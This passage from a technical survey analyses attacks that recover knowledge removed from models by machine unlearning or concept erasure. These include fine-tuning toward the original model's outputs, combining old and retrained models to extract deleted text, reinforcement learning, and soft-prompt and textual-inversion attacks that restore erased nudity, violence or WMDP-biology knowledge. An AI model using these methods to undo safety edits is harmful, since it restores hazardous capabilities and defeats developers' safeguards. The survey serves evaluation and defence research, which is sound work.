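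Suppose again that a prediction is a single number, with $u = 0.2$ and $p = 0.5$. The direction is 0.3, so the target is $0.2 + 1 \times 0.3 = 0.5$ at $\eta = 1$ and $0.2 + 2 \times 0.3 = 0.8$ at $\eta = 2$. The lower target equals the original model's prompted prediction, and the higher one goes 0.3 beyond it. A model that ESD had erased perfectly, with an erasing strength of 1, would predict $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$. Its squared error would be 0.36 against the lower target and 0.81 against the higher one.

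The target is also the same as Liu and Zhang's, with an empty anchor prompt, but Tae and colleagues state plainly that the original model supplies the target. CSR is data-free in that it needs no outside pictures, but the attacker must have a model that can already draw the concept.

The table gives average detection rates before and after the attack. Each row averages over between two and six erasure methods.

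| Erased concept | FLUX, erased | FLUX, after CSR | Stable Diffusion, erased | Stable Diffusion, after CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 5.3% | 22.0% | 9.3% | 48.7% |
| Picasso's style | 11.3% | 73.3% | 16.0% | 85.3% |
| Everyday objects (cat, tower, car) | 13.0% | 60.0% | 14.5% | 62.0% |
| Relations ("A hug B") | 5.0% | 47.0% | 0.0% | 40.0% |
| Violence | 21.3% | 71.4% | 39.0% | 59.9% |
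| Nudity | 7.6% | 50.5% | 8.6% | 40.3% |

For the painters, a picture counts if a 129-artist classifier ranks the right one among its top three. The classifier never ranked either painter first for pictures from the unerased FLUX model, so the low score for Van Gogh may partly reflect how FLUX renders his style. The experimenters left out objects and relations that the original model seldom drew recognisably.

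CSR can also make a concept stronger than it was originally, as Liu and Zhang's attack did for gas pumps. The original FLUX model scored only 19.7% on the nudity prompts, but the average after the attack was 50.5%, a recovery of 356% of the gap between the unlearned and original models' scores. Some of this increase must come from the exaggerated target. On Stable Diffusion, where the original scored 52.3%, the attack recovered 73% of the gap. In a separate test on ESD models, copying the original exactly with $\eta = 1$ gave 17.9% on Stable Diffusion and 10.9% on FLUX, and a larger $\eta$ raised these scores to 33.0% and 38.3%.

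The attack depends on the original model's pictures as well as its predictions. When Tae and colleagues replaced the pictures with landscapes but kept the prompt and the target formula, the two scores dropped to 10.5% and 2.8%. The ESD models had scored 0.7% and 3.5% before any attack, so on FLUX the attack recovered nothing without relevant pictures. This would be surprising if erasure had only disabled the concepts in a way that any training towards them could reverse. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and the experiments include no generator that had never learned the concepts.

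CSR also beat ReFLUX, an earlier attack that trains on real pictures of the concept, in every test on objects and relations. Twenty volunteers saw less of a difference. They rated how clearly the concept had returned in 20 matched comparisons, and gave CSR 4.62 out of 5 and ReFLUX 4.52.

### Restored names for people the training never showed

An attacker can also fine-tune the unlearned model on the original model's answers to questions. Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, tested this on a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question and replies in text. They made it forget the names of three public figures, including the football manager Alex Ferguson, and tried to keep its ability to name seven others. They then showed the original model photographs of the three, recorded its replies, and fine-tuned the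 unlearned model on those replies. The attacker needs the original model but not the names. The attack is not data-free, because it uses photographs from the forget set.

The next table gives the percentage of test photographs in which the model named the person correctly. The original model scored 77.3% on the three people to be forgotten and 81.1% on the other seven. The 1% and 25% are the shares of forget-set photographs used in retraining, and 1% is about a dozen photographs.

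| Removal method | Forgotten three: unlearned | After 1% | After 25% | Other seven: unlearned | After 1% | After 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLUG (edits one layer) | 4.3 | 87.0 | 97.0 | 21.3 | 82.0 | 59.7 |
| RAZOR (edits selected layers) | 6.0 | 78.3 | 95.0 | 40.3 | 82.7 | 20.6 |
| UNDIAL (lowers the scores of target words) | 0.3 | 14.7 | 96.3 | 2.7 | 64.9 | 65.9 |
| HFRU (retrains the vision encoder) | 0.3 | 15.7 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 47.0 |
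| MMUnlearner (edits weights tied to the target faces) | 0.0 | 0.3 | 45.3 | 86.9 | 85.9 | 87.9 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

After SLUG, retraining on a dozen photographs of the three forgotten people raised the model's accuracy on the other seven from 21% to 82%, although none of the seven appeared in those photographs. The photographs could not have taught the model seven other faces, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights, and SLUG had largely suppressed the model's tendency to name anyone. Retraining had the same effect after UNDIAL and RAZOR. The three forgotten names probably survived in the same way, although a dozen labelled photographs could also teach a model to tell three faces apart.

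When more photographs are used for retraining, new learning becomes a better explanation for the regained accuracy. After retraining on 25% of the forget set, the HFRU model named the three forgotten people in 97% of the pictures, compared with 77% for the original model, while its accuracy on the other people fell by half. NPO's resistance to retraining means little, because its unlearned model could hardly name anybody. Among the methods that preserved the model's ability to name the other people, MMUnlearner resisted retraining the longest.

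Lin and colleagues also tried the same retraining with up to 1,000 unrelated pictures from a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The original model again supplied the replies, but the forgotten names did not return, and the retrained model lost some of the other names. More training alone was therefore not enough to bring the forgotten names back.

### Comparing the old model with an exactly retrained one

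An attacker with both the original and unlearned models can also combine their predictions without training either. In *Rethinking Exact Unlearning under Exposure*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) did this to extract removed text even after exact unlearning. The paper was later published at NeurIPS as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*. They produced the original model by fine-tuning a language model on a whole dataset, and the unlearned model by fine-tuning the same starting model on that dataset with a tenth removed.

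The method treats the old model as a new model that has moved part of the way towards the removed text. If $q$ is the distribution of the next token in that text, the assumption is

$$p_{\text{old}} \propto p_{\text{new}}^{\,1-\lambda}\, q^{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, grows with the amount of training on the text. Taking logarithms and solving for $q$ gives, up to a constant,

$$\log q = \log p_{\text{new}} + w\,(\log p_{\text{old}} - \log p_{\text{new}}), \qquad w = 1/\lambda.$$

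This has the same form as the guidance formula for image generators, with the old model replacing the prompted prediction and the new model replacing the unprompted one.

Suppose a medical record begins "The patient was admitted on" and continues with "Tuesday". The old model gives "the" a probability of 0.4 and "Tuesday" 0.3, and the new model gives them 0.5 and 0.05. The old model alone would rank "the" first. With $w = 2$, the combined score is proportional to $p_{\text{old}}^2 / p_{\text{new}}$, which is $0.16/0.5 = 0.32$ for "the" and $0.09/0.05 = 1.8$ for "Tuesday", so "Tuesday" now ranks first. Its low probability under the new model indicates that the old model's prediction relied on information the new model lacks.

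Dividing by a small probability can also give a nonsense token a high score. A token with a probability of $10^{-6}$ in the old model and $10^{-13}$ in the new one would score 10, higher than both words. The attack therefore considers only tokens whose probability in the old model is at least a small fraction $\gamma$ of the most likely token's. With $\gamma = 10^{-5}$, the threshold here is $4 \times 10^{-6}$, which excludes the nonsense token.

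The attacker must know how each removed passage begins. In most tests the known part was the first half of a sentence, and in TOFU it was the question. The table gives the percentage of passages for which the generated continuation contained every word of the true continuation in order. The MUSE benchmark includes BBC news articles, and the WMDP text comes from its general biology papers, not its hazardous questions.

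| Text | Language model | New model alone | Old model alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE news | Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| MUSE news | Llama 2 7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| TOFU | Llama 2 7B | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| WMDP biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| WMDP biology papers | Llama 2 7B | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

On invented patient records, the old model alone completed 14%, and the two models together completed 21%. The benefit of combining them shrinks as the old model memorises more, because it can then reproduce more of the text on its own.

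The new model was trained without the removed passages, so it contains nothing about them, and all the recovered text came from the old model. The new model provided a baseline for what a model would predict without training on the passages, which made the text that the old model had memorized easier to identify. This is a privacy problem for a developer who releases a model, receives deletion requests and then releases a retrained version, but it is not evidence that the retrained version retains any of the deleted text.

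The attack is a bad way to rank removal methods. Wu and colleagues repeated it on TOFU with approximate unlearning in place of retraining. The old model alone completed 7.0% of the passages. Together with the new model, it completed 12.0% after exact retraining, 9.0% after GradDiff, 8.0% after NPO and 7.3% after gradient ascent. Gradient ascent had damaged the model so much that its predictions were no longer a useful baseline. An auditor who relied on this score would conclude that gradient ascent removed the data more thoroughly than retraining without it.

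Defences against comparing the old and new models helped little. Training the new model on additional unrelated text, up to ten times the size of the forget set, lowered the extraction rate only slightly. Adding enough noise to the training updates lowered it to about the rate from the old model alone, but the new model also lost most of what it had learned from fine-tuning.

*TRACE* (2026) removes the need to know how a passage begins, but it requires the weights of both models. It compares the vectors that the two models assign to each token and uses the differences to choose a small set of candidate tokens. It then builds sentences from these candidates, one token at a time, and discards the sentences that score poorly. Many providers keep old versions of their models to reverse faulty updates, and anyone who gained access to that archive would have the weights that the attack needs.

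### The unlearned model as a noisy teacher

Unlike these attacks, the Membership Recall Attack works without the original model. *Recalling The Forgotten Class Memberships* (Sui, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to image classifiers that had unlearned the classes of particular training images. The attacker needs the unlearned classifier and a set of unlabelled images that includes the forgotten ones, so this attack is not data-free either.

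The unlearned model labels the pile of images, and a second classifier, the student, trains on these labels. Many of the labels for forgotten images are wrong, so this is a case of learning from noisy labels. The attack alternates between two steps to deal with the noise.

In the distillation step, the attacker blends random pairs of images, because the unlearned model was not trained to mislabel blends. A student model learns to match the class probabilities that the unlearned model assigns to them. After the first round, the targets also include some of the student's own predictions, to give the unlearned model's wrong labels less weight.

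In the selection step, both models give every unblended image a probability for each class, and the attack multiplies the two probabilities. If the teacher gives an image a 0.2 chance of being a beagle and the student gives it 0.6, the product is 0.12. For each class, the attack keeps a fixed number of images with the highest products and trains the student on them. Even if the teacher now gives a class low probabilities, the attack still selects the full number of images for it. If the attacker has the unlearned model's weights, the attack also trains the teacher on the selected images, which improves the labels it gives the student.

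Sui and colleagues tested eight removal methods. The table shows the results for SalUn, which changes only selected weights. The original models classified all the forgotten images correctly because those images were in their training data.

| Dataset | Forgotten images: unlearned | After attack, outputs only | After attack, with weights | New images: original model | New images: after attack with weights |
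|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes of small pictures) | 11.7% | 61.5% | 99.7% | 83.3% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small pictures) | 22.7% | 35.8% | 94.5% | 64.3% | 56.4% |
| Pets (37 breeds) | 12.8% | 71.2% | 94.8% | 89.5% | 84.9% |
| Flowers (102 species) | 26.7% | 42.9% | 91.5% | 93.9% | 85.7% |

Selection accounted for most of the recovery. On the pet pictures, distillation alone left accuracy on the forgotten images at 10.8%. Adding selection raised it to 71.2%, and training the teacher as well raised it to 94.8%.

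These figures should be compared with the accuracy of a model retrained without the forgotten images. On most of the datasets, the experimenters removed half the images from each of five classes, so a retrained model would still have learned those classes from the other half and would classify many of the forgotten images correctly. The original model's accuracy on new images gives a rough idea of how many. By that standard, the SalUn models had unlearned too much, since they misclassified images that a retrained model would probably have recognised. When the attack used only outputs, the accuracy it recovered never exceeded what ordinary generalisation could explain.

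The results with access to the weights are harder to attribute to generalisation. On CIFAR-100 the attacked model classified 94.5% of the forgotten images correctly but only 56.4% of new ones, although the attack had no labels for either. Generalisation should help with both about equally, so the weights probably still held information about the particular images. The comparison is imperfect because the forgotten images came from only five classes, which may be easier than the other 95. Running the same attack on a model retrained without those images would show whether easier classes explain the gap.

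Sui and colleagues observed that precise unlearning methods made recall easier. The attack recovered the most from models unlearned with methods such as SalUn and UNSC, which the researchers attribute to the better labels that a less damaged model produces. It recovered little on CIFAR-10 after L1-sparse unlearning, which also prunes weights. Accuracy on the forgotten images rose from 15% to 34%, even with access to the weights. But that model classified only 45% of new images correctly before the attack, so it was a poor teacher in general.

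Distillation can also defend against the recovery of removed knowledge. Lee and colleagues train a new student model on an unlearned model's outputs so that the student never acquires what those outputs lack.

### Rewarding the unlearned model for correct guesses

Reinforcement learning can retrain an unlearned model on its own answers, strengthening those that a scorer rates highly. A 2026 experiment applied it to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model after LUNAR had redirected the model's answers about PISTOL's invented contracts. The experiment used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question, scores them, and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

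With rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ for a group of $G$ answers, GRPO gives answer $j$ the weight

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation. If one of 16 answers earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the correct answer gets a weight of about +3.9 and each wrong one about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the group contributes nothing from its rewards. The training can therefore only build on correct answers that the model already produces now and then.

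Before this training, the LUNAR model's first answer was correct for about 5% of the questions, but at least one of 16 answers was correct for about 30%, so the training had some correct answers to build on. After five passes through the questions, the model's first answer was correct for 60%. The largest changes were in layers before the one that LUNAR had edited, so the training seems to have bypassed the redirection and left the edit in place. Removing the redirection directly from the hidden states is a separate attack.

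The scorer measured the overlap between each answer and the true one, so running it required the true answers. It never showed them to the model, but every reward carried some information about them. A scorer that only marks answers right or wrong gives at most one bit per guess. Identifying one date out of 10,000 takes about 13 bits, and 16 random guesses would include it less than 0.2% of the time. A question about the type of contract has far fewer plausible answers, so a model could learn the right one from rewards alone.

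The 30% of questions answered correctly within 16 tries before training is better evidence of leftover knowledge than the 60% score after it, because the scorer had only counted correct answers and had not yet influenced the weights. The score after training is twice as high, so for many questions the right answer was either too rare to appear in 16 tries or was learned from the rewards. Giving the same rewards to a Llama 2 model that had never seen the contracts would show which.

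A model can also recover some knowledge by reasoning, though it could hardly recover an invented contract date this way. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, made three open-weight models unlearn 20 classic algorithms, one at a time, and gave them programming problems that called for the removed algorithm. The models could run their code and submit it to a set of tests. After a failed submission, the unlearned model itself commented on what had gone wrong, so the feedback did not come from a model that knew the algorithm.

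The models' weights stayed fixed at this stage, and the tests showed only whether a program was correct and fast enough. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, one of the three models, still recovered Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm in 55.5% of its attempts. For nine of the 20 algorithms, including Strassen's matrix multiplication, no model succeeded without a hint. When the prompt explained the algorithm step by step, which gave away much of the answer, the two models that reason at length before answering succeeded at least once on all 20.

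Zhao and colleagues cannot tell whether a model that succeeded without hints had reinvented an algorithm or remembered it, because unlearning may have left some of the knowledge behind. They therefore treat the success rate as an upper limit on reinvention. Failure is also ambiguous, because blocking a model from writing an algorithm's name lowered its success rate by 19% to 39% even when its weights were unchanged.

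## Soft prompts that draw out forgotten answers

An attacker can also leave the unlearned model's weights unchanged and search for an input that draws out the removed answer. A typed prompt can only supply vectors that belong to tokens, of which Llama 2 has 32,000. An attacker who has the weights can instead use a soft prompt, which can contain any vectors, and have an optimiser adjust them until the model produces a chosen text.

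Write $E(x)$ for the vectors of the question $x$, $P$ for the $k$ vectors of the soft prompt, and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ for the tokens of the target text. The optimiser looks for the $P$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(P) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta\big(y_i \mid E(x), P, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}\big),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token. Ordinary training uses the same loss, but there the gradient changes the weights $\theta$. Here $\theta$ stays fixed and the gradient changes only $P$. To get one soft prompt that works for many questions, the attacker averages the loss over them.

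What a successful attack proves depends on what the optimiser trained on.

| Training target | What the attacker needs besides the weights | How the attacker tests the result |
|---|---|---|
| The answer sought | The question and its exact answer | On the same question |
| Answers to other questions on the topic | Some questions with their answers | On questions left out of the training |
| Pictures of an erased concept | Between 6 and 30 pictures | On new images of the same concept |

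### A learned word for an erased concept

The image version came first. In August 2023, Pham, Marshall and colleagues released *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, which tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used textual inversion, a technique that normally gives an image generator a new word for something the user has pictures of. The attacker finds pictures of the erased concept with an image search, adds noise $\epsilon$ to them, and adjusts the vector $v$ of a single invented word to minimise

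$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, v, t)\|^2.$$

This is the usual training loss of a diffusion model, where only $v$ can change. The attacker then uses the invented word in an ordinary prompt, such as "a photo of a" followed by the word. Pham and colleagues used 6 pictures for an artistic style, 25 for a person and 30 for an object.

The table gives the average share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object, for the same ten object classes as in Liu and Zhang's experiment. The original model scored 77.9%.

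| Erasure method | Changes the weights? | Before the attack | With the learned word |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Yes | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| UCE | Yes | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Ablating Concepts | Yes | 0.04% | 45.5% |
| Forget-Me-Not | Yes | 3.9% | 44.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | Yes | 10.6% | 40.3% |
| Negative Prompt | No | 28.6% | 76.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | No | 23.0% | 79.5% |

The average across all seven methods rose from 9.9% to 57.9%. But two of them, Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion, only steer the sampling, so they aren't expected to remove the concept from the weights. For the five methods that change the weights, the average rose from 3.5% to 50.0%, closing 62% of the gap.

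Results varied widely by object. After ESD, the learned word brought churches back from 0.8% to 87.4%, more than the original model's 79.6%, but golf balls only from 0% to 28.6%, compared with 96.2% originally. After Forget-Me-Not, churches and English springers stayed at zero. Some of the models that resisted the attack also drew badly for prompts unrelated to the erased concept, so their resistance may only reflect general damage. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* describes a way to check for this, which is to learn a word for a concept that wasn't erased, in both the original and the edited model, and compare the pictures.

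The example pictures might supply what the erasure removed. A word vector in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers, far too few to store thirty photographs, but it could describe a church as a mixture of things the model can still draw. The scores for churches and artistic styles both exceeded the original model's, which suggests that the pictures contribute something. For styles, fifty volunteers rated how well images matched an artist's real work on a five-point scale, and the average rose from 1.31 after erasure to 3.7 with the learned word.

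Pham and colleagues saw this problem and ran two small controls. In the first, they used textual inversion to learn words for four film characters in the original Stable Diffusion. Sonic and Miles Morales appear many times in LAION-5B, a collection of web images that the researchers searched as a stand-in for the training data. Gwen Stacy appears rarely if at all, and Spider-Man 2099 comes from a film newer than the collection. In the second, they trained two small generators on handwritten digits, one without any zeros. In both experiments, textual inversion worked much worse for what the model had not seen. That supports their reading of the main result, but they judged these controls from sample pictures and did not score them. A generator that has seen only nine digits also has much less to draw on when producing the tenth than Stable Diffusion has when producing a church.

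The learned words also work in the original model. Pham and colleagues take this as further evidence that erasure had only moved the concept to a different place among the word vectors. *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens* (2025) reports the same transfer for vectors learned on models erased with ESD, Forget-Me-Not, UCE and SPM, and concludes that the vectors come from the original model. Transfer shows that a vector does not depend on a quirk of one edited model. However, a vector that described a church by its towers and pointed roofs would transfer just as well, so this result cannot settle how much of the concept the erased model retained.

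Removing a concept from the word vectors is hard partly because many different vectors can produce it. *SuMa* (2025) repeatedly learned new vectors for the same concept in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The vectors from the first four rounds all carried a lot of information about the concept, and golf balls and Van Gogh's style seemed to disappear only around the fifth. An edit that redirects the word "church" therefore leaves other vectors that can still produce churches.

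*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) describes later attacks that optimise other inputs, including adversarial image prompts and the random noise from which sampling starts. An image prompt can carry far more information than one word vector, so it is harder to tell which parts of the output came from the model.

### Harry Potter questions with the answers left out

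Six months after the image attack, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, attacked unlearned language models in a similar way. They tested the public Who's Harry Potter model on 55 questions about Harry Potter written by GPT-4. For a question about Harry's two best friends, they trained the soft prompt to produce an opening something like "Certainly, Harry's two best friends are", which left the model to supply the names. The unlearned model answered Sarah and Tom without the attack, but Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger with it.

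The original Llama 2 answered 34.5% of the questions correctly, and the unlearned model 3.6%. The best attack, which used a single vector for all the questions, raised the unlearned model's score to 30.9%. Optimising a separate vector for each question raised it to 25.5%. Using twenty vectors instead of one gave worse results, whether they were shared or optimised for each question. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which a more flexible prompt makes the model produce the opening of an answer without helping it continue correctly. They also trained a vector on a quarter of the questions and tested it on the rest, where it recovered 12 of 42 answers (28.6%).

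The scoring method favours the attack. Schwinn and colleagues ran the model after each of 100 optimisation steps, also decoded answers from its intermediate layers, and counted a question as answered if the right name appeared anywhere in these outputs. With the last layer alone, the best score was 25.5%. The original model had only one try at each question, so the scores of 30.9% and 34.5% are not comparable. Sampling 100 ordinary answers from the unlearned model, with no soft prompt, gave 27.8%. The evaluation also placed the opening in front of the model's continuation. Schwinn and colleagues did not test the opening alone, so it is unclear how much the vector added.

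The attack is still decent evidence that some knowledge survived. Picking the best of 100 outputs gives the attacker fewer than 7 bits of information, since $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$. A model that had lost the name of Hagrid's giant spider would be unlikely to produce "Aragog" in 100 guesses. The unlearned model called the spider "Sprinkles" without the attack but produced "Aragog" under it.

The results on TOFU, the invented biographies, are harder to interpret. Here the target was always "Sure, the answer is", and Schwinn and colleagues measured how many words the output shared with the true answer, again taking the best of 100 outputs. The attack raised this overlap from 0.28 after gradient ascent and 0.26 after GradDiff to between 0.49 and 0.54. But many of the words in a biography are common, and the best of 100 outputs will contain more of them by chance. Schwinn and colleagues did not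 measure this effect by attacking a Llama 2 model that had never seen the biographies.

### The same answers from a model that never saw them

Chen and colleagues included such a model in 2025, but trained their soft prompts on the true answers. They wanted to test a proposed audit based on the idea that, if unlearning has worked, forcing an answer out of the unlearned model should take a longer soft prompt than forcing it out of the model before unlearning. They gave the optimiser a fixed number of steps for each question and doubled the number of vectors whenever it failed, up to 16. The table shows the average number of vectors needed for TOFU.

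| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained on TOFU, then unlearned (seven methods) | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

The Llama 2 model that had learned the biographies needed an average of 2.95 vectors per answer, and the one that had never seen them needed 3.07. The standard deviation across questions was more than 3, and none of the differences between models was close to statistically significant. The audit therefore cannot detect even knowledge that is certainly there. With more optimisation steps, one or two vectors were enough for every answer.

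The unlearned model from Who's Harry Potter needed 4.1 to 6.5 soft-prompt vectors on average, depending on the prompt format. A Llama 3 model that had not unlearned Harry Potter needed 5.6. In the chat format, the soft prompt was hardly necessary, because the unlearned model gave all the forgotten answers when the experimenters rephrased the questions by hand.

Chen and colleagues then tested text that no model could have learned, strings of characters picked at random from the 94 visible ones on a standard keyboard. For each string, they optimised a soft prompt to make the model output it exactly. A one-vector prompt could produce 150 random characters, which is longer than any text in TOFU, and a ten-vector prompt could produce more than 400. (One passage of the paper says 150 tokens, but the experiment counted characters.) Some attempts failed and were restarted with different random settings,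 but none needed more than ten restarts.

A soft prompt is a small set of trained weights. Suppose a toy model multiplies its input by a frozen weight of 2. An attacker can make it output 10 by inputting 5, and can get any other number the same way, even though the weight contains none of those numbers. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, each soft prompt vector consists of 4,096 numbers, so three vectors give the optimiser 12,288 numbers to adjust to fit one sentence. The same technique, called prompt tuning, is used as an alternative to fine-tuning that takes less compute. Training a soft prompt on the exact answer is in effect fine-tuning on the forget set, so its success does not show that the frozen weights contain the answer.

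The vectors might still differ between a model that stores an answer and one that does not. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from a single vector whether the attacked model had been trained on TOFU. The classifier memorised its training examples but failed on vectors from the unlearned models.

### How much a prompt can carry

A vector of $d$ numbers, each stored in $b$ bits, holds at most $d \times b$ bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of size $V$ takes at most $\log_2 V$ bits, so the number of arbitrary tokens $L$ that one vector can encode is limited by

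$$L \le \frac{d \times b}{\log_2 V}.$$

The smallest Llama 3 model uses vectors of 2,048 16-bit numbers and has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the limit is $32{,}768 / 17$, or roughly 1,930 tokens. Models get surprisingly close to such limits. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) optimised one vector per text and found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of a book from it. They required 99% of the tokens to be right, and supplied the correct preceding text at each step. The longest text of random words that the model could reproduce was 792 tokens.

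They also compared old books, which the models had probably seen in training, with fan fiction that appeared online only after the models' release. For both, the longest text a vector could make a model reproduce was 1,568 tokens. On average, the vector allowed the model to predict 1,094 more tokens correctly for the books and 1,072 more for the fan fiction. Having seen a text in training made no visible difference to how much of it a vector could make the model reproduce, which agrees with the TOFU result.

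A prompt made of real tokens carries much less, but perhaps still enough to matter. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, examined an earlier attack by Łucki and colleagues on models that had unlearned the biology part of WMDP. It optimises one string of 100 tokens, which the attacker places in front of every question. With a vocabulary of 32,000, such a string can hold

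$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}.$$

The test has just under 1,300 questions with four options each, and the attacked model answered nearly 55% correctly. It takes $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits to specify one answer, so writing down that many correct answers would take about

$$1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1{,}430 \text{ bits}.$$

In principle, the string could have stored every answer the model got right. It would need to store less than that, because a model gets a quarter of the questions right by guessing.

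Although the string had room for the answers, it may not have contained them. The optimiser in that attack trained on fewer than ten examples, whose correct options amount to less than 20 bits. It had no direct access to the answers to the other questions, and it is hard to see how it could have encoded them. The bit count alone can't prove that the model had leftover knowledge, but the string could have worked by drawing out what the model still knew.

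Feng and colleagues therefore tried to inject knowledge on purpose. They trained a copy of a small Llama 3.2 model on the test questions until it overfitted, then optimised a string on this copy using seven of the questions. When they put the string in front of the questions for the ordinary model, without this training, its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that a prompt can carry knowledge of the forget set into a model.

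A gain of 14 points is about 180 questions, while the answers to the seven examples contain only 14 bits of information. The string may have done something simpler, such as making a small model better at picking a letter in a multiple-choice test. Optimising a second string on the ordinary model would have shown how much the overfitted copy contributed. Under either explanation, a prompt can substantially raise the score of a model that has not undergone unlearning, so a similar rise in an unlearned model is weak evidence of recovery.

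Another result also suggests that the test format affects how much knowledge appears to be recovered. With the optimised string, an unlearned model chose the right letter for 53.9% of the multiple-choice questions, close to its score before unlearning, but when it had to write out its answers, only 26.3% were correct. An attacker who wants the information would need the written answer.

Feng and colleagues propose that every evaluation state an injection budget, a limit on the number of bits the attacker may put in. By this measure, a single vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, about 44 times as much as the 100-token string. They also recommend searching for the shortest string of real tokens that makes the model produce a given passage. If 10 tokens produce a 30-token passage, the compression ratio is 3, and the information missing from the string must have come from the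 model. Schwarzschild and colleagues, who introduced this measure, found the same ratio for Harry Potter text before and after the unlearning in Who's Harry Potter. Predictable sentences also compress well, so the passage has to be one that a model could not complete from general knowledge of the language.

### Prompts trained on some questions and tested on others

A vector's capacity to store answers matters much less if the attacker tests it on questions that weren't used to train it, because the optimiser had no access to those answers. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested their attacks this way in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to make 65 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model unlearn the biology part of WMDP. For each attack that used an optimised prompt, they trained one prompt on 64 questions and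 applied it to all the others, so that a higher score would reflect what the model knew and not an answer forced out of it. For the soft prompt, they also limited how far the vectors could move from those of an ordinary instruction.

The attack needs 64 questions with answers but no text from the forget set. The best of five attacks that used prompts made of real words raised the score after RMU from 26% to 34%. After ELM, which trains a model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject, the score rose from 24% to 38%. After representation rerouting, which pushes the hidden states for the unwanted subject away from their old direction, it rose only from 26% to 28%. The original model also improved, from 70% to 75%, so a few points of any gain may come from better test-taking. For these three methods, the word-based prompts closed between 5% and 30% of the gap to the original model's 70%.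 Across the 65 models, those that recovered more with word-based prompts also tended to recover more with soft prompts.

Even when a soft prompt is tested on questions it was not trained on, a higher score may not reflect leftover knowledge, because the prompt can learn patterns that the questions share. Feng and colleagues found such patterns even in TOFU. They turned its biographies into multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model older than the dataset, on some of them. Its score on the remaining questions also rose, although it had not been trained on those answers. Running the soft-prompt attack on a model never trained on the forgotten data would measure this effect, and any larger gain in the unlearned model would be evidence of leftover knowledge.

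For TOFU, any model that predates the dataset can serve as the control. For hazardous knowledge, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides one. It released several language models of 6.9 billion parameters, some trained from scratch on all the data and others after filtering out documents about dual-use biology. An auditor could unlearn the subject from the unfiltered model, train a soft prompt on some questions, and compare its effect on the remaining questions with that of the same attack on a filtered model. The paper also found that the filtered models can use the missing information when it appears in the prompt, so the control also directly tests how much a prompt supplies.

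*RepSelect* (2026) uses parts of this design with ordinary text. It puts a few example questions and answers from the subject before a new question and measures how probable the correct answer becomes, comparing unlearned models with the model before unlearning. This shows how much of the old ability the examples bring back, but measuring how much a model could learn from the examples alone would require a control model that was never trained on the subject.

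The attack in *The Tokens Remember* (2026) changes the prompt even less. It keeps the same letters but splits them into different tokens, for example by breaking a name that the model would normally read whole into several short pieces. An edit that the developer made with the usual split may not take effect with another one. The attacker supplies only the question, without the answer, any examples or the original model. The attack compares the model's hidden states for different splits and chooses those most likely to bypass the edit. Since it doesn't use the answer to make that choice, the prompt is very unlikely to have supplied the answer.

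*REBEL* (2026) takes the stricter position that no attacker who uses only prompts should be able to reliably recover information that a model has truly forgotten. Its attack evolves prompts over many rounds, using feedback from a judge. The random strings are a counterexample to the general claim for soft prompts. The claim is more plausible for prompts in ordinary words, as long as neither the prompt nor the judge's feedback reveals the answer.

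## Steering hidden states and measuring the knowledge left in them

In activation steering, an attacker who has the weights alters the hidden states while the model answers, without changing the model or the prompt. The attacker finds the vector to add, or the direction to remove, by subtracting the unlearned model's average hidden state on one set of inputs from its average on another, or by taking the difference between the unlearned and original models' hidden states on the same inputs. A vector that comes only from the unlearned model and a bare question cannot bring in an answer from outside the model, unlike a soft prompt trained on that answer.

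### Subtracting an anonymous version of the question

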